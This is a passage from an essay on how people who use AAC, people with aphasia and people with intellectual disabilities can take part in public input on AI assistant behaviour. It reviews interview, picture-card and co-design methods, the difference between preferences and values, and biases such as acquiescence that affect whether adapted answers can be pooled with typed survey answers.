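Walsh and colleagues' advisers said that some AAC users cannot type and others find typing more tiring than talking with a supporter's help, so an online questionnaire is not the easiest option for everyone who has trouble speaking. Walsh and colleagues recommend filling in an "access profile" with each person beforehand, listing how the person communicates, what makes this easier, and who helps and how. One adviser wanted to add a video showing how long it takes to compose a message.

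Because composing messages with AAC takes so long, participants in Molini Pennacchia and colleagues' study could split the interview into several sessions, or receive all the questions by email and reply when they were ready.

People who use AAC could also see the questions before a live interview, which gives them time to think, check whether their device or board has the necessary words, and store answers in the device. One autistic adult in Frisch and colleagues' online discussion explained the limits of preparing this way. This person saves phrases for conversations such as doctor's appointments and tries to prepare for the different directions they might take, but nobody can foresee everything the other person will say. An interviewer who sends questions in advance should expect good first answers and slow replies to follow-up questions.

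The man with motor neurone disease may need no adaptation beyond being able to reply by email over a week or two. Extra time helps the woman with aphasia only if she understands what she is sent.

### Changing the question during the interview

Molini Pennacchia and colleagues prepared a second version of the interview for people who need help with language. It presented one question at a time on a slide, in simple words and with a picture. The interviewer could also change the form of a question on the spot. When one participant did not reply to a question about why something was hard to do, the interviewer acknowledged that it was a big question and suggested using the device to come up with an idea. The participant still did not reply, so the interviewer offered to list possible reasons and let the participant say yes or no to each. The participant agreed.

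Interviewers usually learn to avoid yes/no questions because these produce short answers and suggest ideas to participants. In this case, however, the open question had produced no answer. A list of reasons spares a person with aphasia the search for words, but the interviewer is then the one supplying the reasons. If the participant's real reason is missing, they can only reject the ones listed, so the list should always end with "something else".

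Molini Pennacchia and colleagues accept that interviews with people who use AAC may yield less detail, but argue that this does not justify leaving them out. They planned to choose their method of analysis after seeing how detailed the answers were.

They also accepted any way of answering. If a gesture was clear, the interviewer did not ask the person to repeat the message on a device, because repeating it would have been tiring and might have lost some of the feeling. When the interviewer asked one participant about being around other people, he reached towards his support worker. When asked whether this was important, he said "yeah", touched the picture for "people", and then twice made the sign for "love". A transcript of his speech would contain only "yeah". His mother was there and commented on what his gestures meant, so the interpretation was partly hers.

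The team's transcripts use different fonts for speech, signs and symbols, and describe gestures in words. A public-input process that stores only typed text would need a place to record this information, and someone who was present would have to write it down.

### Talking Mats

Talking Mats is a way of asking for opinions with picture cards. Molini Pennacchia and colleagues describe it as a thinking tool that helps people organise their ideas and gives them something to discuss. A session usually goes like this:

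1. The interviewer chooses one topic, such as "what a computer helper may do for me", and places a picture for it on a mat.
2. Across the top of the mat, the interviewer lays a scale of three pictures that runs from positive through "not sure" to negative. They practise with something harmless, such as food.
3. The interviewer shows the option cards one at a time. Each has a picture and a word or two, for example "read my letters" or "call my doctor". The interviewer asks what the person thinks of it, in a neutral tone.
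4. The person puts the card under one of the three pictures. Someone who cannot handle cards can look or point, and the interviewer places the card.
5. When the person has placed all the cards, they go through the mat together. The interviewer says what it seems to show and asks whether this is right, and the person can move any card.
6. The interviewer photographs the finished mat as a record.

Molini Pennacchia and colleagues also used the method on video calls. The options were boxes at the bottom of a shared slide, and the interviewer moved each one to the column the participant chose. In one face-to-face interview, the participant found it too demanding to place cards while thinking about his answers, so the interviewer placed them where he indicated. Another participant's mother checked the wording beforehand and suggested replacing "doing things for other people" with "helping others".

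With this method, the person doesn't need to find words or remember the alternatives, since earlier answers stay in view. It could help the woman with aphasia a great deal, and also the picture-board user if he understands the scale. The man with motor neurone disease would gain little from it and might find it childish.

The cards restrict what people can say, because the interviewer usually chooses them. Blank cards help if somebody can draw or write what the person means. Lists in ordinary surveys, such as Anthropic's list of 17 hopes for AI, have a similar limit, but a person who can write has other ways to add what the list left out. Researchers need separate tests to find out whether people would place the cards in the same way on another day, or give the same opinions in words if they could.

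### A group discussion in writing

Interviews involve one person at a time, but some public-input processes are designed for people to respond to one another. Frisch and colleagues avoided the pace of live talk by holding a five-week discussion on a web forum, where the five participants could write whenever they liked.

The participants were between 23 and 38 years old. Two used speech-generating apps, one used a communication book and one used American Sign Language. Each week the moderator posted questions on a new theme, such as how other people affected their communication. Participants had to answer within the week but could continue older discussions after that. They used code names and could not contact one another outside the forum. Afterwards, the first author went through the findings with each participant and asked whether they had been fairly represented.

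The five people wrote 64 posts totalling 20,152 words. All called the discussion a positive experience, and almost all wanted to keep it online, anonymous and without fixed times. One said the format allowed for "any amount of thinking between answers". Another thought private interviews or fast live conversations would not have produced such good responses.

One participant complained that they could not always tell which replies were meant for them. Another asked for automatic email reminders, which the forum already offered but nobody had switched on. Frisch and colleagues recommend more practice with the software at the start.

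Five satisfied volunteers are not enough to show that the format works for AAC users in general. Participants had to be fluent in English and able to post on a forum, and people who hate writing had little reason to apply. One participant mentioned having autistic friends who "absolutely hate text-based communication". The five wrote an average of about 4,000 words each. At two words a minute, the man with motor neurone disease would need more than 33 hours to write that much, or nearly seven hours a week. He could take part with shorter posts, but other people would still write most of the discussion.

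### Drawing for people who cannot draw

Design workshops often ask people to sketch or build what they want, which excludes those who cannot use their hands. Frisch and Vertanen planned online workshops in which autistic adults, therapists and support workers would design a new AAC system. Participants who could not draw would sketch with a partner. The group would turn the sketches into a rough prototype, let users test it, and revise it twice before building the final version. The organisers also planned to ask participants which parts of the process were hardest.

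In *Aligned Co-Design*, Beneteau, Hiniker and colleagues (2024) piloted a method in which the researcher draws. They asked six adults who used assistive technology, such as eye control or adapted mice, to design something that would make creative activities more accessible. Only one of the six used AAC to communicate.

Each participant first met a researcher on a video call. They made sure screen sharing did not interfere with the participant's software, and the researcher learned how the participant showed yes and no. The researcher then asked about the participant's interests and sketched their ideas on a shared screen while they talked. Within three days, the researcher sent a summary with drawings and short notes, which the participant could correct in any format. The participant also decided when to meet again. In the second call, they settled the final design by discussing its benefits,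 its essential features and who might use it.

Drawing exposed misunderstandings early. One participant wanted a tool for cutting off dead flowers, and the researcher drew scissors with a handle and asked about finger holes. The participant replied that these weren't needed because the tool would open and close by itself. If they had only talked, both might have kept saying "scissors" while picturing different things. Drawing can also represent how software behaves. Another participant wanted a dictation program to show tone of voice, and the researcher drew a loud voice producing capital letters and a sarcastic voice producing italics.

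The gap between the calls also let people leave without embarrassment. One participant withdrew then because they were in poor health and wanted to save energy for family, and the researchers could still use the ideas from the first call.

Beneteau and colleagues present this method as a proof of concept and did not compare it with others. All six participants could read, and none reported a diagnosed cognitive disability. The method requires people to read and see, though more drawing and less text might open it to others. The forum discussion also required people to read and write well. An organiser who copied these two methods would reach the man with motor neurone disease but not the woman with aphasia or the picture-board user.

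### Prototypes and scenarios for people with aphasia

Designers working with people with aphasia tend to give them something to react to. Beneteau and colleagues describe a 2012 study in which Kane and colleagues worked with five adults at an aphasia centre for six weeks. The researchers presented ready-made scenarios and prototypes of a communication tool, and refined the prototype based on the participants' reactions. In a 2023 project by Curtis and colleagues, speech and language therapists and other specialists commented on the early prototypes, and adults with aphasia joined later, in group sessions with polished versions.

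Objects can also replace some of the talking. Wilson and colleagues (2019) observed how autistic children at primary school used physical objects to convey meaning, and interviewed the children's teachers and therapists.

People can show that a prototype is annoying much more easily than they can explain in the abstract what a good one would be like. The woman with aphasia could try two versions of a tool, push one away and keep the other, without producing a sentence. But somebody else has chosen the two versions. When specialists comment first, as in Curtis and colleagues' project, they rule out some possibilities before anyone with aphasia sees the result. Beneteau and colleagues explain the use of ready-made material by noting that aphasia can make it hard to come up with ideas at the start. Some people with aphasia could probably contribute at that stage if they had pictures and time,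 so organisers should offer them the chance before deciding that they cannot.

### Sessions, money and staff time

Published accounts tend to report sessions and payments but seldom total staff time. Frisch and colleagues paid $40 for each completed week, up to $200 per person. They checked the forum twice a day, or 70 times over five weeks for five participants, and sent three reminders before each deadline. At nearly seven hours of typing a week, the man with motor neurone disease would have earned about $6 an hour, so organisers should consider paying slow writers for their time.

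Beneteau and colleagues needed two video calls per person and had to prepare a summary between them. Molini Pennacchia and colleagues held a preparatory meeting and then one or more interviews. They also offered to pay for professional carers' time, so that participants would not use up their publicly funded support hours on the research. Participants who wanted privacy from their own carers could ask for a co-researcher to support them instead, and the team budgeted for this too.

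Trust can take longer to build than these schedules allow. Walsh and colleagues' advisory group met for an hour every three weeks for more than a year. At first some members hesitated to contradict the coordinator. She let them practise on minor subjects such as pop culture and kept repeating that she wanted their opinions even if they differed from hers. In time they disagreed openly. In a single-session consultation, an organiser might hear only polite answers. A few minutes of practice at disagreeing would help, though probably not as much as a year of meetings would.

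Adapted sessions would take an AI developer roughly six hours of staff time per person, assuming three one-hour meetings and another hour to prepare and write up each one. About five people in a representative British panel of a thousand could benefit from AAC, so their sessions would take about 30 hours. If all 35 or so people with some speech, language or communication need wanted the same support, the sessions would take about 210 hours, or between five and six weeks of one employee's time, though many of them would need less.

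Designing the cards and consent materials and training the interviewers would cost extra, but about the same amount for five participants as for fifty. This is a reason to recruit more people with communication disabilities than a proportional sample would contain.

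## From preferences about a device to values about AI behaviour

Adapted interviews and workshops get answers from people whom a text survey would miss, but most of those answers are about communication aids. The second premise requires that people can also express views about how an assistant should behave towards millions of users.

### Wants, preferences, values and public judgments

Suppose the man with motor neurone disease tells an interviewer that he wants faster word prediction. He may want it only because it is evening and his eyes hurt. Frisch and colleagues suggest that people with his illness may want less predicted text early in the day and more as they tire, so this may be a passing want, and he might answer differently the next morning.

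The interviewer then shows him two programs, one that suggests the next word and one that suggests whole sentences, and he picks the first. This preference depends on the options he was given. He might have picked the second program if its sentences had sounded more like him.

Suppose an interviewer asks a man to explain a preference about his communication device, and he says he minds a machine finishing his sentences. This is a value if he would still mind when the sentences were accurate and saved him an hour a day, and if he would think it a loss to stop minding. Values can conflict with what a person wants in the moment. On a bad evening, for example, he may accept a whole sentence from the software and regret it afterwards.

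He may also hold that no assistant should speak for a person unasked. This is a public judgment, a view about how AI should treat everyone, including people who enjoy having their sentences finished. It does not follow from his value, because he could prize his own words and still think that other people should choose for themselves. In that case, a setting on his own device would satisfy him. A user who loves sentence prediction could also think that developers should leave it off until someone asks for it, because some people cannot easily object.

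Public-input processes mainly need public judgments, because these are relevant to a model's rules and defaults. An analyst who recorded the man's first remark as support for assistants that take more initiative would be recording the opposite of his opinion.

### What AAC users have told designers

Privacy is a recurring concern. Kudryashov's *Participatory Design of Augmentative and Alternative Communication (AAC) Technology with Autistic Adults* describes two one-hour online sessions with five autistic adults who sometimes have difficulty speaking, chosen from 87 people who answered a screening survey. The participants listed what a future device must have, what would be nice to have and what it must not have, then picked their top three. They named 27 features, and all five agreed that privacy was a top priority. One participant, a law student, feared surveillance and court orders for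 his data, and thought he could lose a job over privacy problems.

Several participants went further and said that the AAC user, not parents, guardians or professionals, should always control privacy and tracking. Although the session was about devices, this is a public judgment that would apply almost unchanged to a general-purpose assistant whose developer must decide whether a carer may read a user's conversations. Kudryashov, who is also autistic and sometimes has difficulty speaking, showed participants some personal ideas and sketches to get them started, and told them they were free to disagree. Some of the participants' ideas may still have come from those examples.

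Some people who wanted privacy were still willing to share data. *Spurring innovation in AAC technology through collaborative dreaming and needs finding*, by Lorah, MacNeil and colleagues, reports interviews and group discussions with 13 adults with developmental disabilities. A researcher who uses AAC led most of the sessions. Participants said they would share data if they saw a clear benefit and trusted the people collecting it, and one would have worried less if nobody made money from it. They imagined devices that would listen to the other speaker and suggest suitable replies, such as a list of baseball teams when somebody asks for their favourite. They also asked how the other speaker could consent to this, especially a stranger whom the device might film, so concern for other people limited a feature they wanted for themselves.

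AAC users disagree about how much of a message software should write. *AI and Accessibility* (2026), from the American technology trade association CTA, describes focus groups that the disability organisation CommunicationFIRST held with AAC users. Participants praised software that predicts several words at once and wanted more of it, but one warned that suggested edits "can change what you are really trying to say". An AAC user writing in Communication Matters' *When the Conversation Doesn't Wait* enjoys a tool that turns a few keywords into relaxed banter, but says slowness is not a barrier in another part of their creative work.

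Beneteau, Curtis and colleagues (2026), in *I did not know people talk without thinking about it*, interviewed nine literate adults who use speech-generating devices to get advice on designing AI agents that attend meetings in a person's place. One participant, Jade, rejected AI help: "I want to use my own words." None of the nine used AI to compose their speech, so Jade was not judging from experience. Another, John, feared that AI would strengthen the prejudice that AAC users are not expressing their own thoughts. After major speeches, people had asked him how the machine knew what to say.

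Professionals may not guess these concerns correctly. According to a conference abstract from ISAAC, the international society for AAC, professionals worry about software altering or inventing content, while AAC users worry about style and tone and about others unfairly doubting their authorship. An organiser who consulted only therapists might therefore ask about accuracy but not tone.

Opposite preferences can also come from the same value. In Kudryashov's sessions, Catherine liked the synthetic voice because it made people listen when they refused to look at her screen. Wei disliked it in online classes because it made everybody notice him. Both may want to decide when to attract attention. A questionnaire that asked them to choose between a more and a less noticeable voice would record only that they disagreed.

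Frisch and colleagues argue that designers miss such things when they measure only speed and accuracy, because people can enter text quickly while losing control or their own voice. They suggest that users could look back through their messages and rate how well the AI-assisted ones matched what they meant, and how much control they had kept. This could help separate wants from values, since people would judge the software when they were no longer in a hurry. The suggestion is untested, and they base their argument on earlier research, not new interviews.

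Kadeem, a participant in Beneteau and colleagues' study, said that bank staff had hung up on him because they thought he was an AI. People who speak with their own voices might never think of this problem. Kadeem objected to proposed laws for detecting AI because he expected them to harm AAC users. Beneteau and colleagues concluded that listeners should be able to tell AI-written speech from a person's own words spoken in a synthetic voice. That might protect Kadeem, but it could also require some of the detection he fears. The researchers would have to show him the proposed rule to find out whether he supports it. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check its final proposals with the participants in its 2025 survey either.

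### What people with aphasia have told designers

In *Design Probes for AI-Driven AAC*, Mao, Lee and colleagues (2025) worked with 11 people with aphasia. They interviewed seven, using storyboards to explain what AI might do. Eight people, including four of those interviewed, later tried four working prototypes. The prototypes used AI to help with grammar, errors and finding words, and generated pictures so that users could check a meaning. The output was sometimes not what the user intended.

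Participants wanted more than faster communication. One man said he did not want to say only "I am good", but "wanted to say more". A woman described feeling guilty after saying Monday when she meant Wednesday. Participants also asked for slow, brief speech and for technology that does not keep changing. Some of these wishes apply directly to general-purpose assistants, which often give long answers and change with every update.

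Two of the seven had never heard of AI, and a third was unsure what it could do. An interviewer would have to explain AI to them before asking how it should behave, and could easily suggest an opinion in the explanation. Most participants could say more than the woman with aphasia described earlier. The man whose aphasia was perhaps most like hers attended with his mother, who answered some of the questions.

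### Values that the researchers named

A list of values may reflect the analysts' ideas more than those of the people they studied. *A Stakeholder Value Framework for Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (Zolyomi, Koushik and colleagues, 2025) is based on a survey of 13 AAC users and 14 parents, teachers and therapists who talk with AAC users, followed by written interviews with seven of the users. The researchers asked what made AAC easier or harder to use and how it affected social life, rather than asking directly what people valued. They then sorted the replies into themes: ease, fulfilment, acceptance, adaptation and safety.

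The framework also includes autonomy and justice, which Zolyomi and colleagues added after reviewing published research. Both values come up often in arguments about AI. AAC users may still care about them even though neither was a theme in their replies, because a question about what makes a device easier to use is unlikely to prompt an answer about justice. An organiser who wants to know what AAC users think is fair will have to ask about fairness, in words or pictures they can use.

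Zolyomi and colleagues also removed four incomplete survey responses, from people who had answered only the multiple-choice questions or typed random text. Here too, data cleaning may have excluded people who find writing hard.

### The missing study of general-purpose assistants

Kudryashov, Lorah, Beneteau, Zolyomi, Mao and their colleagues heard from at most 51 AAC users and people with aphasia in total. None set out to ask how a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude should behave. Other researchers have come closer, but they included few people with communication disabilities or asked different questions.

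The American Foundation for the Blind (AFB) surveyed 1,735 American adults in 2025, of whom 1,070 had disabilities. People could answer online, by video call or in American Sign Language, and AFB offered the questions in plain language. According to AFB's *Aspirations for Future AI*, respondents wanted to know what data AI systems collect, to be able to delete it, and to have people review important decisions. A respondent who stutters said that voice systems should give people with speech impairments more time, which is a view about how assistants should treat a whole group of users. But the survey covered disabled people who already used AI at least occasionally, and AFB mainly compares disabled with nondisabled respondents and blind with sighted ones.

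Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, did ask about general-purpose assistants. They interviewed 12 disabled adults about what they tell assistants about their disability and what the assistants should remember. Participants liked not having to repeat themselves, but objected when information about their disability turned up in conversations where it did not belong. They wanted to control where it could be used, how long the company kept it and who had access. Eight people discussed a switch for each message, and four of them did not want one. Only one of the 12 reported a speech or communication disability, and one a cognitive disability.

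CTA also reports a survey of 406 people on cognitive and intellectual disabilities. Respondents most often named attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, autism and dyslexia, none of which is an intellectual disability. The questions were about how people use AI and what gets in their way. Only one of Lorah and colleagues' 13 interviewees had an intellectual disability.

No published study appears to have asked a group of AAC users, or of people with intellectual disabilities, how a general-purpose assistant should behave in contested cases, such as a conversation about suicide or a request for political arguments. The man with motor neurone disease can give his views if he has time, so the second premise is safe to assume for him. It is a reasonable guess for the woman with aphasia, but there is almost no evidence either way for the picture-board user.

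### Familiar devices and contested cases

A sceptic can object that design sessions are poor preparation for public input on AI. An AAC user knows more about living with the device than the designer does, and can test a prototype by using it. Nobody has that kind of expertise about how an assistant should answer a stranger. One prompt in the OpenAI study that Hitzig and colleagues describe concerned the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In another, a manager who thought women too emotional for leadership asked how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. A good answer to such questions has to weigh the interests of people outside the conversation, whereas a person choosing a voice for their own device can simply pick the one they like.

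However, people discussing a design sometimes make general judgments without being prompted, as Kudryashov's participants did when they discussed guardians. In *Designing is Imagining*, Sedgwick and Fuller (2024), who both use AAC, analysed the conversations they had while designing a logic game for learners with developmental disabilities who also use AAC. Over three 90-minute meetings they moved from the rules of the game to how teachers should treat such learners, and criticised lessons in which pupils have to comply and cannot choose their own questions. Both were experienced activists, and one had wanted to do a doctorate in mathematical logic, so their example is weak evidence about people who find abstract discussion difficult.

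OpenAI also asked its participants to judge replies to particular requests, not to state abstract principles. If evidence from concrete examples cannot support conclusions about an assistant's behaviour, OpenAI's results cannot support them either.

Moving from examples to principles is uncertain even when people can write fluently. Hitzig and colleagues tested whether the criteria that participants had written and rated could predict how people ranked new replies. In a follow-up with 982 participants, people preferred the reply that scored higher on these criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores fell short partly because people disagree with one another. They ordered about 75% of pairs the same way as the whole group's average ranking. Adapted methods should be held to a similar standard rather than expected to predict perfectly.

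An organiser could use examples that need far less reading than OpenAI's did. Suppose actors film three short scenes in which a man with a speech device sees his doctor. His AI assistant waits while he types in the first, suggests words on the screen in the second, and answers the doctor for him in the third. The woman with aphasia could point to the scene she would want for herself. The interviewer could then introduce a new patient, whose wishes nobody knows yet, and ask what the assistant should do for him. If she chose suggested words for herself but waiting for the new patient, she would show that she separates her own preference from a rule for other people. If she chose the same scene twice, the interviewer would need another example to learn whether she had noticed that the two questions were different.

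Short scenes work best when the issue is how an assistant treats the person using it. They are less suitable for the Senegal prompt, where the disagreement was largely about the tone and content of a written answer. They also cannot easily show what happens when an assistant does the same thing millions of times. OpenAI's text examples had the same limitation. Participants judged each behaviour in isolation, and internal reviewers then had to consider risks such as mass manipulation, which no single conversation reveals. Anyone answering from examples alone would miss those risks, whether or not they have a disability.

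### Jaworska on the capacity to value

A harder form of the objection is that people who cannot reason about hypothetical cases have only likes and dislikes, not values. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska rejected a similar idea about people with Alzheimer's disease in her article *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999). She was responding to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who had argued that people with advanced dementia can no longer judge what makes their life as a whole good, and that carers should therefore follow the wishes they expressed when they were well, even if they now seem to want something else.

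Jaworska replied that a person can value something without an overview of their whole life. People who value something think it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, and they usually judge themselves by how well they live up to it. A mere desire is different, since a smoker may be happy to lose the craving for a cigarette. One of her examples of valuing is Dr B, a man with Alzheimer's disease who treated his part in a psychologist's research as serious scientific work and dismissed the activities at his day centre as filler. She also argued that other people can help someone reason from a value to a decision. Dr B can supply the value, and his carers can work out which plan for the day respects it.

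Her argument matters here because people with dementia are the largest group in Creer and colleagues' estimate of who could benefit from AAC. It also suggests that interviewers can look beyond general statements to feelings, such as pride in having finished a message alone or shame when somebody else finishes it. Most people with intellectual disabilities have not lost abilities they once had, so her claim that valuing can outlast other capacities does not describe them. But if valuing does not depend on those capacities, a person who never had them may have values too.

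Jaworska was writing about how to care for one person, and her conclusion does not extend easily to rules for everyone. If the picture-board user takes pride in choosing his own symbols, his supporter can reasonably conclude that an assistant should not choose them for him. But if the supporter also concluded that assistants should never complete anybody's message, the supporter would be making that public judgment for him. Jaworska's argument also shows only that a person may still be able to value things, so somebody still has to find out what this man values.

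### Preferences that people form while answering

Psychologists have found that people often have no existing preference and construct one when asked. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic demonstrated this in 1971 with pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Each was worth about $3.95 on average. Participants often chose the safer bet, but when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they often asked more for the riskier one. Of 173 participants, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. People seem to focus on the chance of winning when they choose a bet and on the size of the prize when they price it.

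Both answers were sincere, and neither is obviously the real preference. The same applies to questions about AI. OpenAI acknowledges that the prompts it selected shaped the feedback it received, and ranking four replies probably draws attention to different things than rating criteria does. An AAC user in a study of AI-suggested jokes noticed a similar effect in conversation, saying that the AI "matched my intentions and also influenced it", according to the University of Maryland College of Information's *The AI That Tells a Joke With You*. So picture cards are not unusual in partly forming the answers people give.

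The options offered influence some people's answers more than others'. Fluent writers can add what the options left out, but a picture-board user can only push the cards away, which the interviewer may read as tiredness. Familiarity also matters, because people are more likely to form an opinion on the spot about something they have never considered. Many AAC users have years of experience with machines that finish their sentences, so their answers about whether a machine should do this may be steadier than the general public's, but they have no such advantage on questions about political persuasion.

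An organiser can check how much of an answer came from the method by asking again in a different way. The woman with aphasia could choose between filmed scenes one week, then arrange cards the next, with the options in a new order and one or two of them replaced. If both times she rejects the assistant that answers for her, the order of the options is unlikely to be the reason.

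## Whether an adapted question gets a comparable answer

Suppose the woman with aphasia rejects the assistant that answers for her, first in the filmed scenes and again with the cards. Her answer is stable, but the organiser still has to decide whether to add it to the answers that a thousand people typed after reading a paragraph. Under the third premise, the organiser may add it because the answers are comparable.

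Answers can be called comparable if two people who hold the same view, one using cards and the other typing, are equally likely to end up in any given category of the results. If using cards makes people more likely to express approval, card users will look keener on AI than people who type, even if the two groups think alike.

### How adapting a question changes it

A hypothetical consultation might ask people whether they agree that "An assistant should not pass on a user's health information without consent, unless somebody is in serious danger." A plain version might be "Should the computer keep secrets?", which leaves out consent, health and the exception. A woman who wants the assistant to call an ambulance in an emergency might answer no and appear to oppose privacy. The organiser could instead ask two questions, "You tell the computer you are ill. Should it tell your family?" and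 "You are in danger. Should it call for help?" These preserve more of the original if analysts read the two answers together.

Smaller changes can also affect the answers. *Successful interviews with people with intellectual disability* describes interviews with 29 adults in the north of England about sex, risk and daily life. To avoid negative questions, the interviewer asked "Do you hate broccoli?" instead of "Do you not like broccoli?" The new question is clearer, but someone who mildly dislikes broccoli should now say no. The interviewer also dropped the question "What do others like about you?" because nobody in the pilot could answer it. Questions about how an assistant should treat strangers may be similarly hard to answer, since they also require imagining someone else's point of view.

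Pictures can suggest a meaning that the words would not. In the same interviews, a picture of a man opening an oven led several people to talk about danger. That was useful in a study of risk, but it would have distorted the answers in a survey about cooking. A padlock on a card about privacy could likewise make people think of being locked out.

Testing the pictures beforehand catches some of these problems. Bunning, Alder and colleagues, in *Co-production and pilot of a structured interview using Talking Mats®*, worked with ten people with learning disabilities on a picture-card survey about watching television. The researchers replaced symbols that the participants rated badly. Clock faces seemed to confuse the participants, and daily events such as mealtimes worked better for showing the time. But an analyst could not simply merge the replies with those from a standard survey, because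 "after dinner" is not the same answer as "at eight o'clock".

A set of cards can also lack the person's own answer, because somebody else selects the vocabulary, as *Putting words into their mouths* (2004) points out. Bunning and colleagues included 138 television programmes in their draft, 89 of them identified by their collaborators, and kept blank cards for missing programmes. The collaborators also used technical words such as "freeview", which an organiser aiming for simple vocabulary might have left out. A list of television programmes can be checked against published schedules, but there is no equivalent for opinions about AI, so organisers should record "none of these" as an answer in its own right.

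### People who say yes to both questions

The best-known threat to comparability is acquiescence, a tendency to say yes regardless of the question. In 1981 Carol Sigelman and colleagues reported on interviews in which they had asked people with intellectual disabilities pairs of questions with opposite meanings, so that anyone who said yes to both contradicted themselves. They concluded that many people said yes when in doubt. They also described recency, a tendency to choose the last option in a list. An interviewer who replaces a list with yes/no questions to avoid recency may therefore get more acquiescence.

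Opposite questions also show how much acquiescence distorts a total. Suppose 100 people answer, 20 of whom say yes to everything, and 56 of the other 80 want a rule. The interviewer will count 76 people in favor. If the interviewer then asks whether people would rather not have the rule, 44 will say yes, including the 24 who oppose it and the 20 who say yes to everything. The two totals add up to 120, which is 20 more than the number of people, because 20 said yes to both questions. Without them, support is 56 out of 80, or 70%. This calculation assumes that everyone else says yes to exactly one of the questions, and it does not show what the 20 think.

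Later researchers doubted that acquiescence was a trait of the people who showed it. According to *Successful interviews with people with intellectual disability*, Rapley and Antaki objected in 1996 that the earlier studies included no detailed transcripts, so readers could not check what the interviewers had said. Finlay and Lyons argued in 2002 that people may say yes because they do not know the answer or because the question is too long or complex. Their 2001 review, *Methodological issues in interviewing and using self-report questionnaires*, lists types of questions that cause trouble, including those that ask for generalisations or judgments of quantity.

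One man in the English study had just explained that staff chose his clothes every morning. When asked "Are you happy with that?", he said he was quite happy, but when asked whether he would rather pick his own, he said he would. He may have missed the words "with that" and answered whether he was happy in general. Another man said he did not know what a character in a story should do. The interviewer pressed him with two opposite suggestions, and he accepted both.

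Finlay and Lyons's explanation gives organisers a reason to improve their questions before blaming the respondents. Although a few transcripts can show that a better explanation is possible, they can't show how often it is right. A mistaken yes also distorts the total, whatever caused it.

The interviewer in the English study handled doubtful answers case by case, asking for more detail or repeating a question with the options in a different order. A bare yes or no usually did not count unless something else supported it. One woman nodded and loudly said yes to holding hands, spending time together, cuddling and kissing, then firmly said no to sex. Her earlier answers were credible because her expression changed and she said no.

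In the Collective Constitutional AI experiment, by contrast, an "Agree" vote counted without any explanation. If an organiser discarded unexplained answers from people with intellectual disabilities but counted everyone else's, the disabled participants would have to meet a stricter standard. It would be fairer to include a few questions with opposite wording in every version of the survey, since participants without disabilities also sometimes agree with whatever they read.

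### Tests of Talking Mats

In Talking Mats, people answer by placing cards on a scale, which avoids yes/no questions at least until the interviewer checks the finished mat. Murphy and Cameron (2008) tested the method with 48 people at four levels of comprehension in *The effectiveness of Talking Mats with people with intellectual disability*, and compared it with each person's main way of communicating. Talking Mats scored higher on every indicator. The 30 people who used it effectively tended to understand more language than the other 18, who would presumably need a different method.

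These scores do not show whether the cards ended up in the right places. *Using Talking Mats to support conversations with communication vulnerable people* (Stans, Dalemans and colleagues, 2019) explains that observers rated such things as how well the person understood the topic, how engaged they were and how well the researcher understood their views. An interviewer who confidently misread someone might still score well. Stans and colleagues found no published data on whether the later version of this rating scheme measures what it is supposed to.

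Their review covers 12 studies published up to 2016, none of them a randomised trial. Researchers involved with the company that sells Talking Mats carried out six of the 12. Only one study checked the method against another questionnaire, which was about children's anxiety before an operation.

In another of the 12, young people with learning disabilities sorted photographs of activities twice and put 92% under the same symbol both times. This is encouraging, because people sorting at random would not be that consistent. However, someone who put every photograph under "like" would score 100%, whatever they thought of the activities. A repeat session is more informative if it includes something the person is known to dislike.

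The first randomised trial appeared in April 2026. *Talking Mats and self-perceived involvement for service recipients with dementia* (Bångsbo, Dunér and Olsson, 2026) assigned 101 people receiving home care in Sweden to plan their care with Talking Mats or in an ordinary conversation. Afterwards, the two groups did not differ significantly in how involved or satisfied they felt.

The cards may still have helped. People in both groups already reported feeling very involved, which left little room for improvement. The same staff held both kinds of conversation, so their training in Talking Mats may have improved the ordinary ones. About a quarter of participants did not complete the first set of questions, and about a third did not complete the second. The trial measured how people felt about the conversation, and someone can feel involved while the interviewer misunderstands them. An earlier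 study of 18 people with dementia found a clear advantage for the cards on the same questions, but organisers should not expect that result to hold everywhere.

Pooling answers adds the problem of turning card placements on a mat into data. *Analysing and reporting Talking Mats research*, a 2024 review, found that few researchers had analysed the placements as numbers and that many had described their methods too briefly. In *Triangulating visual and verbal data to enhance research interviews*, Harper, Burton and colleagues asked six people with learning disabilities about their sleep, both with cards and in words, so they could compare each person's two answers. This design would suit public input on AI, though a developer would need many more than six people.

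### Questionnaires with pictures and plain words

Easy Read documents combine short sentences with pictures, mainly for people with intellectual disabilities. Aphasia-friendly questionnaires use similar techniques. Both show that large adapted surveys are practical, but their designers seldom test whether a standard version would get the same answers.

*What do stroke survivors' value about participating in research* (Weerasekara, Baye and colleagues, 2021) reports 445 responses to a survey with short questions, bold keywords, plenty of white space and icons beside the answers. The respondents included carers, and not all the stroke survivors had aphasia. Only 113 people wrote an answer when asked which problems researchers should study, while 286 answered a multiple-choice question about becoming more involved. An analyst who relied on the written answers would have heard from fewer people,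 probably those who found writing easiest.

Darkow, Plotho and colleagues (2026) surveyed 260 people with aphasia in Germany and Austria for *Influence of the Big Five personality traits on intensive therapy adherence*. They tested the questionnaire on 11 healthy people and five with aphasia, and revised it six times until nobody was unsure about anything. Among participants with a record of who answered, 57% answered alone, 24% had help and 19% had relatives answer for them. The share with relatives involved rose from 12% in mild aphasia to 63% in severe aphasia. If the severe and mild groups had answered differently, either the aphasia or the relatives' involvement could have caused the difference.

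Darkow and colleagues' survey also contained a standard personality test, which measures each trait with two statements that point in opposite directions. Answers run from 1 to 5, and the analyst reverses the score for one statement. Someone who fully agrees with every statement therefore gets a 5 and a 1 for each trait, which average 3. An analyst who sees only the averages cannot distinguish this person from someone with a moderate personality. Analysts of a survey about AI should look at the separate answers before combining them.

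In *Supporting Persons With Severe Dementia in Communicating Their Preferences*, Burshnic and Bourgeois (2020) asked 21 care-home residents how important various activities were to them, with and without photographs and captions, in sessions a week apart. The residents asked for clarification less often when they had the pictures, but their answers were not significantly more consistent. Ten listeners who did not know the residents found them equally easy to understand either way. So pictures can make a question easier to follow without making the answers more consistent, although a study of 21 people could easily miss a moderate improvement.

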